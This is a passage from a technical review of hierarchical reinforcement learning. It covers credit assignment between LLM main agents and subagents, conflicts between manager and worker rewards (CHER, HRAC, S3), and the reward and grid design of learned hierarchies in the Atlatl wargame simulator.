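| Starting model | 72.50% | 403 | 12.89% |
| Main agent only, frozen subagents | 70.39% | 422 | 11.21% |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 13.84% |
| Both, with LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 9.87% |

Training with frozen subagents and training both levels with shared credit each left the system less accurate than it was before training. The two versions differ by only 0.61 percentage points, which is too little to prefer either on accuracy, since BrowseComp has 1,266 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Training both levels reduced the number of steps by almost a quarter compared with freezing the subagents.

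LEAD-RL deals with the credit problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing the subagents. During training, a separate language model sees the correct answer and labels each subagent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. Whether or not the team's answer is right, a helpful report can't receive a negative learning signal and a harmful one can't receive a positive signal. Suppose a subagent rules out a wrong candidate, but the main agent ignores its report and gives the wrong answer. Shared credit would train the subagent to avoid repeating its useful work, whereas LEAD-RL doesn't penalize it.

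This method scored 3.1 points higher than training with frozen subagents. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent, though the true standard error is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions. The result suggests that joint training can beat freezing if it assigns credit well. Training both roles with shared credit produced the highest rate of harmful reports, which supports Moonshot's worry about credit.

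### What the manager inherits from its workers

A frozen worker keeps its weaknesses. If the designer stops training the worker before it has mastered subgoal A, the manager has to use subgoal B, even if A would be better, however long the manager trains. A manager can sometimes do better than any single worker by combining them, as PHANG-MAN's selector did, but it can't add a skill that none of them has.

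Two versions of PHANG-MAN give a rough test of this. They had the same design, but the Control Zone worker had trained for one week in one and two weeks in the other. The difference between wins and losses rose from 56 to 77 with the longer training. An increase was expected, but this one is only about one standard error.

A manager also learns to compensate for its workers' particular errors. In the earlier example on a line, the worker gets only to 4.2 when ordered to 6, so a manager that needs it at 4.2 learns to order it to 6. If the designer then substitutes a perfect worker, the same order produces a worse result, because the new worker goes all the way to 6 and overshoots by 1.8.

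Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of substitution can easily happen with language models. The main agent and its subagents often share one model, so a designer may train the main agent with frozen subagents and then use the updated model for both roles. The main agent then has to work with subagents it never trained with. If the BrowseComp test of frozen subagents used the updated model for both roles, the mismatch could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

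A manager can keep some of what it has learned when its workers are replaced. In WideSeek-R1's tests, the trained lead agent still did better than an untrained one when it worked with untrained subagents. Changing the number of workers may also matter. Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, and Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, can use up to 300. According to Zhang, few researchers have studied whether an orchestrator trained with a team of one size can manage a team of another size.

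## What happens when the levels are rewarded for different things?

A frozen worker no longer changes, but it still behaves as it learned to under its own reward, which may conflict with the manager's. Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding deliberately separates the two rewards, so each level can increase its own reward while reducing the other's.

### How one level's gain becomes the other's loss

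Suppose a manager sends its worker to collect an item four squares ahead and allows six steps. The manager receives 10 for the item but loses 8 if the worker crosses a hazard on the direct route. The worker can avoid the hazard by walking along the next row. At each step, the worker's reward is minus the number of squares left to go, a simple version of HIRO's reward.

| Route | Squares left after each step | Worker's reward | Manager's reward |
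|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the hazard | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 2 |
| Detour along the next row | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −15 | 10 |

The worker learns to take the direct route because the hazard doesn't affect its reward, and more training strengthens this habit. The manager can work around it by ordering the worker to the next row first and then to the item. That takes an extra decision, and the manager must place subgoals precisely enough to steer the worker. The longer an order lasts, the more of the route the worker chooses, so this conflict can get worse if designers lengthen orders to suit a larger map.

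The manager can also give impossible orders without lowering its own reward. Suppose the worker can walk 10 units in the ten steps it has for each order. It ends up in the same place whether the manager sends it to a target 10 or 20 units ahead, and the manager gets the same reward. But if the worker's reward at each step is minus its remaining distance to the target, its total is −45 for the near target (9 + 8 + … + 0, negated) and −145 for the far one (19 + 18 + … + 10, negated), even though its steps are identical. If the worker were rewarded only on arrival, the far order would give it nothing to learn from.

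### Adding the worker's return to the manager's

CHER, short for Cooperative HiErarchical RL, is the method that Kreidieh and colleagues used to make the manager take the worker's reward into account. It adds the worker's expected return to the manager's objective:

$$J'_m = J_m + \lambda J_w$$

$J_m$ is the return the manager expects from the task, $J_w$ is the worker's expected intrinsic return, and $\lambda$ sets how much the worker's return counts. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the worker's return contributes −0.45 for the near target and −1.45 for the far one, so the manager now has an incentive to choose the near target.

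CHER also calculates how to improve the subgoal. During training, it treats the subgoal as an output of the manager's network that feeds directly into the worker's, so it can work out how a small change in the subgoal would affect the worker's return and adjust the manager accordingly. In the example, moving the far target one unit closer raises the worker's return by 10. This calculation needs subgoals that vary continuously, so it wouldn't work directly for an Atlatl Manager that chooses among nine areas.

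Kreidieh and colleagues compared CHER with the same hierarchy at $\lambda = 0$, with ten training runs each. In Ant Gather, the task with apples and bombs, CHER learned more slowly at first but reached a peak return of 4.10, compared with the standard hierarchy's 3.04. In a traffic task, automated vehicles had to smooth out stop-and-go waves on a single-lane highway. CHER reached 4,546 and the standard hierarchy 3,852, and only CHER clearly raised the average speed of the traffic. Adding CHER to HAC improved HAC's performance on Ant Gather, but CHER did better without HAC.

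The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the task, and probably on the size of the map too. Kreidieh and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.02. In the walking example, the worker's penalties total 45 for an order to go 10 units in 10 steps and 190 for an order to go 20 units in 20 steps. If a designer doubles both the distance and the duration of orders, the worker's return counts about four times as much, so a $\lambda$ tuned on a smaller map may be too large for a bigger one.

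### Keeping subgoals within reach

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the manager's choice of subgoals. Their method, HRAC, discourages any subgoal that the worker couldn't reach before the manager's next decision. It measures distance in steps:

$$d(s,g) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{steps to get from } s \text{ to } g \text{ under policy } \pi]$$

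When there are walls, the number of steps needed to reach a spot differs from its straight-line distance. A spot 2 units away on the other side of a wall might take 30 steps to reach. HIRO limits how far away a subgoal can be along each axis, so it wouldn't rule out this spot.

The manager should choose subgoals with $d(s,g) \le c$, where $c$ is the number of steps between its decisions. In the walking example, it loses nothing by doing so, because the worker takes the same steps whether it is sent to 10 or 20. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally for deterministic environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They take the shortest path to a distant subgoal and replace that subgoal with the state the path reaches after $c$ steps. A perfect worker takes the same $c$ actions either way, so the best plan is still available.

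In practice, HRAC uses a penalty instead of a strict limit:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\gamma^t r_t - \eta\,\max\!\left(\frac{d(s_t,g_t)}{c} - 1,\; 0\right)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the manager's decisions, $r_t$ is the task reward collected during an order, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $c = 10$, a subgoal 8 steps away has no penalty, one 20 steps away has a penalty of $\eta$, and the spot behind the wall has a penalty of $2\eta$. The experiments used $\eta = 20$.

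The agent must estimate these distances from experience. It keeps a table of the places it has visited and marks two places as near if it has ever gone from one to the other within $c$ steps. A neural network then learns to predict which pairs are near. Changes in the worker's policy help, because the agent's journeys then come from many policies, and one of them may have found a short route.

But the table grows quickly with the map. In the ant tasks, Zhang and colleagues divided the map into one-unit squares. A 20×20 map has 400 squares and 160,000 ordered pairs, while a 40×40 map has 1,600 squares and 2.56 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete table isn't practical for very large state spaces and suggest compressing the states or learning distances in another way.

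HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached better final results on four of five tasks, with five runs for each. The four included a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, and an ant maze with sparse rewards. On the fifth, a grid maze that rewarded every step toward the goal, the two methods did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the manager a reward of −1 for each subgoal that was too far away. This did worse than HRAC's penalty, which indicates both that a subgoal was a bad choice and how to change it.

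The proof doesn't cover random environments, but in the grid worlds the experimenters replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with random ones. HRAC also kept its lead over HIRO on the ant tasks when they added noise to the robot's position.

### Rewarding predictable results

A worker may be able to carry out an order that still turns out badly. In Ant Push, the robot can easily reach the movable block, but pushing it the wrong way permanently blocks the route to the goal. Srivastava and Jerath designed S3 (Stable Subgoal Selection) to make the manager account for this kind of risk. They added S3's extra reward to HRAC, so comparing HRAC with and without it shows what the reward contributes.

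S3 measures how much the place where the worker ends up varies for a given order, and gives the manager an adjusted reward:

$$\Phi_{t+c} = -\beta\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t)$$

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+c} - \Phi_t$$

In these formulas, $t$ counts single steps, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the trace of the covariance, $\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}$, is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. A neural network estimates the variance from past orders and their results. It represents the possible results as a mixture of several bell curves, so it can distinguish between two very different outcomes instead of averaging them.

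Suppose one order takes the worker near 0 or near 10 on a line, with equal probability and a variance of 1 around each point. The total variance is 1 + 25 = 26. A second order always takes the worker close to 5, with a variance of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\Phi$ is −2.6 after the first order and −0.1 after the second.

The table gives success rates and standard errors after 5 million steps of training, averaged over five runs.

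| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

S3 has a clear advantage only on Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a chasm to cross it. The differences on the other two tasks are well within the margin of error. HRAC's average on Ant Push equals its standard error, which implies that only one of its five runs ever succeeded, and that it did so about 90% of the time. With results this uneven, five runs are too few to rank the methods on that task.

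### Do these methods make the manager too cautious?

CHER, HRAC and S3 all change what the manager learns but not the worker's reward, so the worker still has no reason to avoid the hazard in the first example. These methods could also lead the manager to tell the worker to stay put, because that is the easiest and most predictable order.

In the walking example, a worker told to stay still earns 0 instead of −45. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a CHER manager would tell it to move only if moving raised the task reward by at least 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the increase would have to be at least 4.5. When Kreidieh and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on Ant Gather, small values improved the worker's reward but made little difference to task performance. Moderate values gave the best results, and large ones slowed or stopped learning. This fits the objection, although learning can stall for other reasons.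 The largest values didn't improve the worker's own reward much either.

HRAC gives no extra reward for staying put, since it treats all subgoals reachable within $c$ steps equally. But this $c$-step limit can be too strict for an imperfect worker. In the earlier example on a line, the worker reaches only 4.2 when ordered to 6, so a manager that needs it at 6 has to order it to about 8.5. If even a perfect worker could cover only 6 units in the time available, HRAC would penalise that useful order.

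Short orders also require the manager to make more decisions on a larger map. With $c = 10$, a journey of 100 steps takes at least 10 orders and one of 400 steps takes at least 40. Strict Subgoal Execution avoids this by encouraging fewer, more distant subgoals, but the worker must be able to reach them.

Srivastava and Jerath answer the objection by arguing mathematically that S3's adjustment shouldn't change which plan is best. The adjustment subtracts reward for an unpredictable order but adds it back at the next decision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an order with $\Phi = -2.6$ loses 2.574 when it ends. The next decision's reward includes an extra 2.6, which is also worth 2.574 after discounting, so the two cancel.

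This argument has gaps. The paper's published algorithm leaves out $\gamma$, so the order loses 2.6 and gets back 2.574. That difference is small, but the last order of an episode never gets its penalty back. This hardly matters in an episode with 100 manager decisions. A Commander in Atlatl makes only about two per game, so with this reward about half of its orders would keep the full penalty. The manager also bases its choices on the current state, which may not reveal the previous order. It could therefore fail to connect the returned reward with the order that caused it, and learn to be more cautious than the theory predicts. Srivastava and Jerath describe the resulting choices as risk-averse.

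The experiments suggest that this caution doesn't severely limit the agent. In Ant Push, as training progressed, the worker ended up closer to its subgoals and farther from the area where it could block its own route. The agent also completed Ant Fall 37% of the time, which it couldn't have done by standing still.

A wargame might be a harder test for S3, because the results of sending units into a fight can vary much more than the results of sending them to an empty corner. A larger map could also make S3 more cautious. If the spread of results doubles along with the width of the map, the variance quadruples, and $\beta$ would need adjusting. Lengthening the orders also has limits. When Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals from 5 to 100 steps on Ant Maze, S3 finished fastest with 10, learned about as well with 20, and became unstable at 50 and above.

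### The reward for Managers in Atlatl

Black's Managers trained with scripted Operators, which have no reward of their own, but the Operators' rules could still conflict with the Managers' orders. An Operator on its way to an Objective Area stops to attack any enemy next to it, even if its Manager would do better to keep it moving. The Manager's reward can also conflict with the game score that Black used to judge the agents:

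$$R = \max(R_m - P_g,\, 0) \times \frac{S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}}} + B_t I_t$$

The Manager receives this reward each time it is due to make a new decision. $R_m$ is the score its own units have earned since the last decision, counting damage to the enemy, their losses and any cities they hold. $P_g$ is a penalty of 25 points if the Manager has chosen the same Objective Area as another Manager, and 0 otherwise. Black included this penalty so that Managers would share an area only when doing so brought a large advantage.

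The rest of the formula is the same as for Black's flat agents, except that $S_{\text{now}}$ and $S_{\text{start}}$ cover only the Manager's own units. Losses count as zero, gains are worth less to a weakened group, and $B_t I_t$ adds 25 points at the end of the game. According to Black, the bonus discourages units from moving into the enemy's attack range on the last turn.

The table shows what a Manager with three infantry units, or 300 points of strength, would receive in several situations.

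| Score since last decision | Strength left | Same area as another Manager? | End of game? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | 240 | No | No | 48 |
| +60 | 240 | Yes | No | 28 |
| −10 | 290 | No | No | 0 |
| −200 | 100 | No | No | 0 |
| −200 | 100 | Yes | No | 0 |
| −10 | 290 | No | Yes | 25 |
| −200 | 100 | No | Yes | 25 |

Losses of 10 and 200 both earn zero, and at the end of the game both earn 25. The larger loss can matter later because it reduces the group's strength. If the group then gains 60 points without further losses, it receives 58 after the small loss but only 20 after the large one. If it never makes another gain, the Manager's rewards are the same in both cases.

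The penalty for sharing an area also disappears when a group is losing. The group's reward is already zero, so nothing discourages the Manager from sending that group to the same place as another.

Ignoring losses can also make bad gambles look attractive. Suppose an attack is equally likely to gain 100 points and lose none, or to gain none and lose 150. It loses 25 points on average, but the Manager's average reward is 50 because the losses aren't counted. The lost strength would reduce the Manager's later rewards, though not necessarily by enough to stop it from choosing the attack. Such a reward pushes the Manager toward recklessness, the opposite of the problem with CHER and S3.

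Rewarding each Manager only for its own units also creates a conflict between Managers. Suppose one group loses 80 points holding off the enemy while another holds a city for ten phases and earns 240. Blue is 160 points ahead, but the first group's Manager gets no reward for its part. It would have received the same reward for staying out of the fight, and its units would have kept their strength.

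Even the end-of-game bonus could encourage a Manager to give orders that its units never finish. Black's discount factor was 0.93. If the learning algorithm applies it once per decision, the bonus is worth 25 when the current order is the last one but only 17.4 when five more decisions follow. A Manager decides again only after its units arrive, so one that expects no other reward would do best by keeping them from arriving.

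Black reused the formula for one of the Commanders, adding up the results of all the units under its command. Judging from the formula, this could cause a problem, though Black did not test this. On a board where nearly every game is lost, most orders would earn either 0 or 25 no matter how badly they went, so the Commander would have little to learn from. If an order had a 5% chance of producing a gain, the Commander would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one gain, or about 30 games at two decisions per game. With a reward that included losses, the Commander could learn to tell a bad order from a disastrous one much sooner.

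The problem was probably less severe for Black's Commander. Its average score was well below zero, but the scores varied so much that about a third of its evaluation games would have ended above zero if the scores were normally distributed. These scores are for the whole blue side after training, so they only roughly indicate how often the Commander received a useful reward while learning.

The same reward also worked well in an earlier experiment, where Managers with scripted Operators beat a fully scripted agent on 10×10 boards with ten repeated starts. Only one of the seven learned Managers in the later three-level hierarchy used this reward. Black trained the other six with different rewards, including one for preserving strength and one for damaging the enemy regardless of losses.

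Black names the reward structure as one possible reason the full hierarchy performed poorly, along with insufficient exploration, settings that weren't retuned after the levels were combined, and other problems in fitting the parts together. Black doesn't test these causes separately and leaves aligning the rewards better to future work. To isolate the effect of ignoring losses, one could retrain the same Commander with the $\max$ removed from its reward and everything else unchanged.

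## How much detail should the manager see and order?

Even with a well-designed reward, a manager can only learn to respond to differences it can observe. Its observation granularity is how finely its input divides the environment. Its action granularity is how many different orders it can give and how precise those orders can be. Designers often keep both coarse so that the manager has less to learn, but a coarse view can hide details that should affect its orders.

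Compressing the input is a form of state abstraction, a function that maps each full state to a simpler one:

$$\phi : S \to S_\phi$$

If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the manager can't tell the two states apart and has to treat them the same way. Researchers call this aliasing. It reduces reward when the best order differs between the two states. When the same order is best in both, aliasing does no harm and can speed up learning, because experience in one state also applies to the other.

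In Black's hierarchies for Atlatl, the program divides the board into cells and adds up the strength of each side's units in each cell. One red unit with 100 points therefore has the same total as two red units with 50 points each. The two weak units can occupy two hexagons and attack separately, but either one leaves the board if it takes any damage. Ordering a quick attack might therefore be a good choice against them but not against the strong unit.

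The Manager can't tell these cases apart from the strength total alone. It also receives a count of each type of unit in the cell, but this doesn't always help because the count covers both sides. Suppose a cell contains three infantry units and each side has 100 points there. Two weak blue units from another Manager's group could be facing one strong red unit, or one strong blue unit could be facing two weak red ones.

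### What the Managers and Commanders observed

Black first tested Managers with scripted Operators on 10×10 boards, then built the three-level hierarchy with coarser grids. Each Manager or Commander receives 17 grids, which contain much the same features as the 18 grids given to the flat agents.

| Level | Area observed | Grid | Hexagons per cell | Numbers in the input | Orders available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
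| Manager, first version | 10×10 | 7×7 | about 2 | 833 | 49 |
| Manager, three-level version | 10×10 | 5×5 | 4 | 425 | 9 |
| Commander | 20×20 | 5×5 | 16 | 425 | 9 |

The first version kept more detail than the cell sizes suggest. A 7×7 grid doesn't fit evenly over a 10×10 board, so the program divided each hexagon's value among the cells it overlapped, in proportion to the overlap. A unit in the second column of the board, for example, contributed 43% of its strength to the first column of cells and 57% to the second. Every column of the board gives a different split, and so does every row, so the Manager could in principle work out which hexagon a unit was in if no others were nearby. If several units were close together, their shares would mix and their positions would become ambiguous.

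To save computation, Black's three-level version instead gives a hexagon's whole value to the nearest cell. A lone unit could then be in any of four hexagons in a Manager's cell, or any of 16 in a Commander's. A blue and a red unit in the same Commander cell might be next to each other or several moves apart.

A unit's exact position probably matters less to a Commander than to a Manager. A Commander's order gives each unit 20 turns, and an infantry unit can cross a cell in about four turns, so its exact starting hexagon soon stops mattering. A Manager can decide again as soon as its units have arrived, so it has more chances to use precise positions.

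### How an order becomes an area

The first Managers chose one cell in their 7×7 grid. The program then made an Objective Area from the hexagon at the centre of that cell and the two rings of hexagons around it, up to 19 hexagons in total.

In the three-level version, the program places a separate 3×3 grid over the area, and the Manager chooses one of its nine cells. The program then draws a 5×5 square around the centre of that cell, shifting it if part falls outside the area. A Commander's orders work the same way but produce a 10×10 Operating Area on the 20×20 board. Black switched to squares because calculating rings of hexagons took too much computation for the larger areas.

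The nine orders use nine of the 36 positions where a 5×5 square fits in a 10×10 area. After shifting, the left squares always cover columns 1 to 5, the right squares cover columns 6 to 10, and the middle squares overlap both. Every hexagon is in at least one Objective Area, so no place is out of reach. An agent limited to hallway options could not reach the middle of a room.

However, the Manager loses some useful combinations. Suppose a city is in column 2 and an enemy is in column 6, both in the fourth row. The first version could choose an Objective Area centred on column 4 that contained both. None of the nine squares contains both, so the Manager has to send its units to either the city or the enemy and leave the other outside their view. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar loss with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent from learning the movements but may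 fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push.

The two grids also fit together badly. In the 5×5 view, the middle cells cover columns 5 and 6, but the left squares end at column 5 and the right squares begin at column 6. If a city is in one of these cells, the view doesn't show whether the left or the right square would include it. The Manager can choose the middle square, which includes the city either way, but that might exclude an enemy near the edge. A Commander has the same problem with columns 10 and 11 of the larger board.

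### Why Black made the grids coarser

Black judges an abstraction by three requirements from Abel's dissertation. It should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and compute, and reduce the time or data needed to make good decisions. The first requirement usually favours a finer grid and the other two a coarser one.

The first Managers had trained on the same ten starting positions, and Black couldn't get them to play well from new ones. A Manager in the three-level hierarchy might face almost any position, so it had to cope with new starts. To make this easier, Black reduced both what the Manager saw and the number of orders it could give.

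A rough count shows how much the change could save. Suppose a Manager keeps a table with an entry for every order in every situation, and a situation records only which cell each of its three units is in. The number of entries would be

$$49^3 \times 49 \approx 5.8 \text{ million} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 25^3 \times 9 \approx 141{,}000$$

The finer version has 41 times as many entries. Black's agents use neural networks, which can generalise between similar entries, so the difference in training should be much smaller. But a manager still has to try its orders, and a Commander that makes two decisions per game would need 450 games to try each of nine orders 100 times, or 2,450 games with 49 orders.

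Black later suspected that the change had taken too much control from the Managers. In the dissertation, Black suggests that having only nine orders may have kept them from fine-tuning their decisions, and that the 5×5 view may have hidden information they needed. Both explanations are plausible, but Black didn't test either. The three-level hierarchy also had a larger board, an extra level and fresh starts, any of which could have made the Managers less effective.

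Black provides some indirect evidence about how much detail a manager should see. Black trained networks to predict a game's final score from the observations at each level, with a separate network for each way that level could play. The predictions explained 89% to 98% of the variation in scores for Operators, 86% to 94% for Managers, and only 50% to 68% for Commanders. Black partly attributes this decline to the higher level of abstraction. However, Commanders also played longer games with more units, and their networks trained on a third as many examples, so their scores would have been harder to predict even with a more detailed view.

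More detail alone might not have been enough. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy*, Rood (2022) had already tried a much finer design in Atlatl, where the manager observed the whole board and could send each worker to any hexagon. According to Black, the hierarchy showed no sign of learning. Rood blamed unpredictable workers, so we can't tell from the failure whether the finer grid helped.

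A direct test would train four Managers from scratch with the same budget, one for each combination of the two views and the two sets of orders. If the 49-order Managers did better with either view, the loss of control would be the more likely problem. They might do worse at first and overtake the others later, so the test would need to compare them at several points in training.

### When does merging states cost reward?

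Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, prove a limit on the error that comes from grouping states together. An agent that uses these groups has to follow the same policy in every state within a group. With $\bar V$ as the best value the agent can calculate using the groups and $V^*$ as the true optimal value of each state,

$$\max_s |\bar V(\phi(s)) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{2\epsilon + \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

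Here $\epsilon$ is half the largest difference in optimal value between two states in the same group, and $\delta$ measures how much reward the agent can lose in a single decision because all states in a group must share an action. Both are zero if each state has its own group.

Suppose a group contains two states. In one, only an order to go left earns 10 points, and in the other, only an order to go right does. After each decision, the agent is equally likely to be in either state. An agent that can tell them apart earns 10 points every time, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ both states have a value of 100. Since their values are equal, $\epsilon$ is zero. An agent that can't tell them apart averages 5 points whatever it does, so $\delta$ is 5 and its value is 50. The loss of 50 is the largest the limit allows.

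The values of these states alone give no reason to separate them, so Guan and colleagues use Q-values, which also depend on the action, to decide where the agent needs more detail. Their algorithm divides the environment into squares that can each split into quarters, much like the regions in Dayan and Hinton's maze. It estimates the Q-values each quarter would have, splits a square where they differ enough from those of the whole square, and merges quarters where the difference is small. A penalty on the number of squares keeps the grid from becoming too fine.

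The grid changes more slowly than the policy so that the agent has time to adapt to each version. Otherwise the agent would have to learn while the grid kept changing, much as a manager has to learn while its worker is still training. Guan and colleagues report that their agent needed far fewer states and learned from less experience than standard actor-critic agents.

*Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) describes an earlier method that divides groups of both states and actions, choosing the groups whose members differ most. The method can halve a group along each variable or cluster similar states, and the clusters needn't form a regular grid.

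In Atlatl, a manager could benefit from small cells near a city or a fight and large ones over empty ground. But the simulator puts cities and units in different places from game to game, so a fixed grid that suits one game might not suit the next. The cells would have to follow the units and cities, as the local view in Black's board-size experiment follows the unit about to move.

### What does an order need to tell the worker?

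An order is also a compressed message. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) study how to represent subgoals so that little reward is lost. They judge a representation by the expected reward of the best hierarchical policy that could use it. They then derive limits on how far that reward can fall short of the best possible, and turn those limits into training objectives. On difficult simulated control tasks, their hierarchies outperformed those using existing methods.

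This measure assumes that both levels are as good as the representation allows, so it captures the loss that more training can't remove but not the time needed to learn. A representation with 49 areas could score better than one with nine and still be worse for a Manager with a limited training budget.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies a kind of information that a subgoal must preserve in hierarchies that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The manager gives the worker an encoded version of a target state. HIQL, a common method, learns this encoding by predicting values, which depend on how far away the target is.

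Their simplest example is a worker on a number line. If the worker is at 5, targets at 4 and 6 are both one step away and have the same value. An encoding that keeps only the distance predicts the value perfectly, but it gives the worker the same message for both targets, so the worker can't know whether to go left or right.

Hyeon and colleagues measure the missing information as

$$\Delta_A = I(A;\, G \mid S, Z)$$

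In this formula, $A$ is the best action, $G$ is the true subgoal, $S$ is the state and $Z$ is the encoded subgoal. The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the true subgoal would add to what the state and the encoding already reveal about the best action. The encoding is action-sufficient if $I$ is zero. On the number line, if both targets are equally likely, $I$ is one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The paper proves that more training can't make up for this missing information, because it isn't in the worker's input.

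To test the idea, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4×4 grid in which an agent can move, pick up either of two cubes and put it down. The environment is small enough that they could calculate the optimal actions and the missing information exactly. Across many encodings, success depended much more on preserving information about actions than about values. An encoding that kept only the target's direction, without the distance, still tended to work, while one that kept only the value often failed.

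They then tested a simple remedy on a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They learned the encoding while training the worker to predict good actions. The table gives average success rates for moving cubes, with eight training runs for the main comparison. The flat agent is GCIQL, a standard method without a manager.

| Cubes | Flat agent | Hierarchy, uncompressed subgoal | Hierarchy, encoding learned from values | Hierarchy, encoding learned from actions |
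|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69% | 27% | 26% | 42% |
| Three | 30% | 23% | 16% | 41% |
| Four | 1% | not reported | 1% | 28% |

The encoding learned from actions made the largest difference with four cubes, where the other hierarchy almost always failed. The flat agent was clearly best with two cubes but did no better than that weaker hierarchy with four. How much a manager helped therefore depended on the size of the task and the information in its orders. With a noisier dataset, changing the encoding helped less, raising success from 25% to 29% with two cubes and from 2% to 8% with four.

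In a separate test, the experimenters replaced the manager with a planner that always supplied correct subgoals. Workers using the encoding learned from values still did much worse, so the manager's mistakes can't explain the whole difference.

The results for uncompressed subgoals are just as relevant to the choice of grid. These subgoals contain everything the worker could need, but they did worse than the encoding learned from actions. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant details, which make a good subgoal harder for the manager to predict. Choosing the right details mattered even more when the agents worked from images. On one task, the success rate was 5% with the encoding learned from values and 53% with the one learned from actions.

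An Objective Area in Atlatl doesn't include the Manager's reason for choosing it, which may be important. The Manager may give the same order whether the goal is to hold a city or to destroy an enemy next to it. An Operator can work out the right choice if it depends only on what is inside the area, but if it depends on reinforcements approaching from elsewhere, the Operator lacks the information and the order isn't action-sufficient. Adding an instruction such as "hold" or "attack" would double the number of orders to 18, still far fewer than 49.

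The two levels may also need different degrees of precision. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level counts a goal as reached when the environment's own test for success is met, while the lower level has to match its target in every dimension. If the task is to put a cube in a certain place, the upper level can ignore where the robot's arm ends up, but the lower level may have to control the arm exactly. Ignoring irrelevant differences at the upper level improved all the hierarchical methods in the comparison.

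*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the precision vary from one decision to the next. The planner starts with the final goal and estimates how hard it would be to reach. If it is too far, the planner proposes an intermediate target and checks that, repeating until it finds a target within reach or uses up its allowed attempts. Suppose the worker can manage 10 steps and each proposal halves the distance. A goal 40 steps away then takes two proposals, and one 80 steps away takes three. The method can therefore handle a larger map with a little more planning, if its distance estimates stay accurate.

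### How much should the worker see?

A worker can often manage with less information than the whole task requires. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses walking up a corridor as an example. Three tasks may have no situations in common when each is considered as a whole, but the corridor part can be the same in all of them. A worker that observes only what matters in the corridor can learn this skill once and reuse it in each task, without ruling out the best overall plan.

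In Atlatl, a worker with a small view can play on a board of any size, but one whose input covers the whole board has to train again whenever the board's dimensions change. Rood tried both views. The local one showed each worker only the 5×5 block of hexagons around it. According to Black, workers with this view levelled off at a reward of about 20, while workers that observed the whole board reached about 140.

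This seems to contradict Black's board-size experiment, where the local view did better than the global one on every board. The likely explanation is that Black's local view also had an outer ring that summarised the rest of the board. That ring would tell a unit roughly where even a distant city was, whereas a unit with Rood's view couldn't detect a city three hexagons away. On a 20×20 board, a 5×5 block covers only about 6% of the hexagons, so a worker without a summary would often have nothing to react to except its order.

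Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two studies also used different scenarios and training set-ups, and Rood's workers were part of a hierarchy, while Black's agents in that experiment were not. A simple check would be to retrain Black's local-view agents with the outer ring set to zero. If their scores fell below those of the global-view agents, the summary would be the main reason for the difference.

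Black's three-level hierarchy removed most of this summary. Its Operators still used the 7×7 view with an outer ring, but the program first set everything outside the Objective Area to zero. The ring was therefore empty for an Operator at the centre of its area, and for one in a corner it could summarise only the far side of that area. These Operators were more like Rood's workers than the flat agents that had done well with a local view.

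Black trained the Operators separately on 5×5 boards with nothing beyond the edge, so hiding the surroundings kept their input similar to what they had learned from. This choice also follows Dayan and Hinton's principle that each level should observe only what its own job requires. But an enemy just outside the Objective Area can attack on its next turn, so an Operator's job depends on what is nearby. Restoring the ring would give the Operator some warning without enlarging its input, though the Operator would first need to train on boards that extend beyond its area.

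## What happened when learned hierarchies were tried on larger boards?

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have tried three hierarchies with learned levels in Atlatl. The first failed to learn. The second beat a scripted agent by a wide margin on a 10×10 board, but only from starting positions it had trained on. The third had three levels and lost heavily on a 20×20 board. The larger board may not be the main reason for that loss, because the third hierarchy differed from the second in many other ways and some of its parts were already doing poorly on smaller boards.

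### A feudal hierarchy that didn't learn

In 2022, Rood built a feudal hierarchy whose manager gave each worker its own target hexagon. On a 10×10 board, such a manager would have 10,000 possible combined orders for two workers and $10^{24}$ for twelve. A deep Q-network picks one option from a list, which is impractical with so many options. Rood therefore trained the manager with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that can choose a row and a column for each worker separately. The workers used deep Q-learning, with at most seven options for infantry and 19 for units that could move two hexagons.

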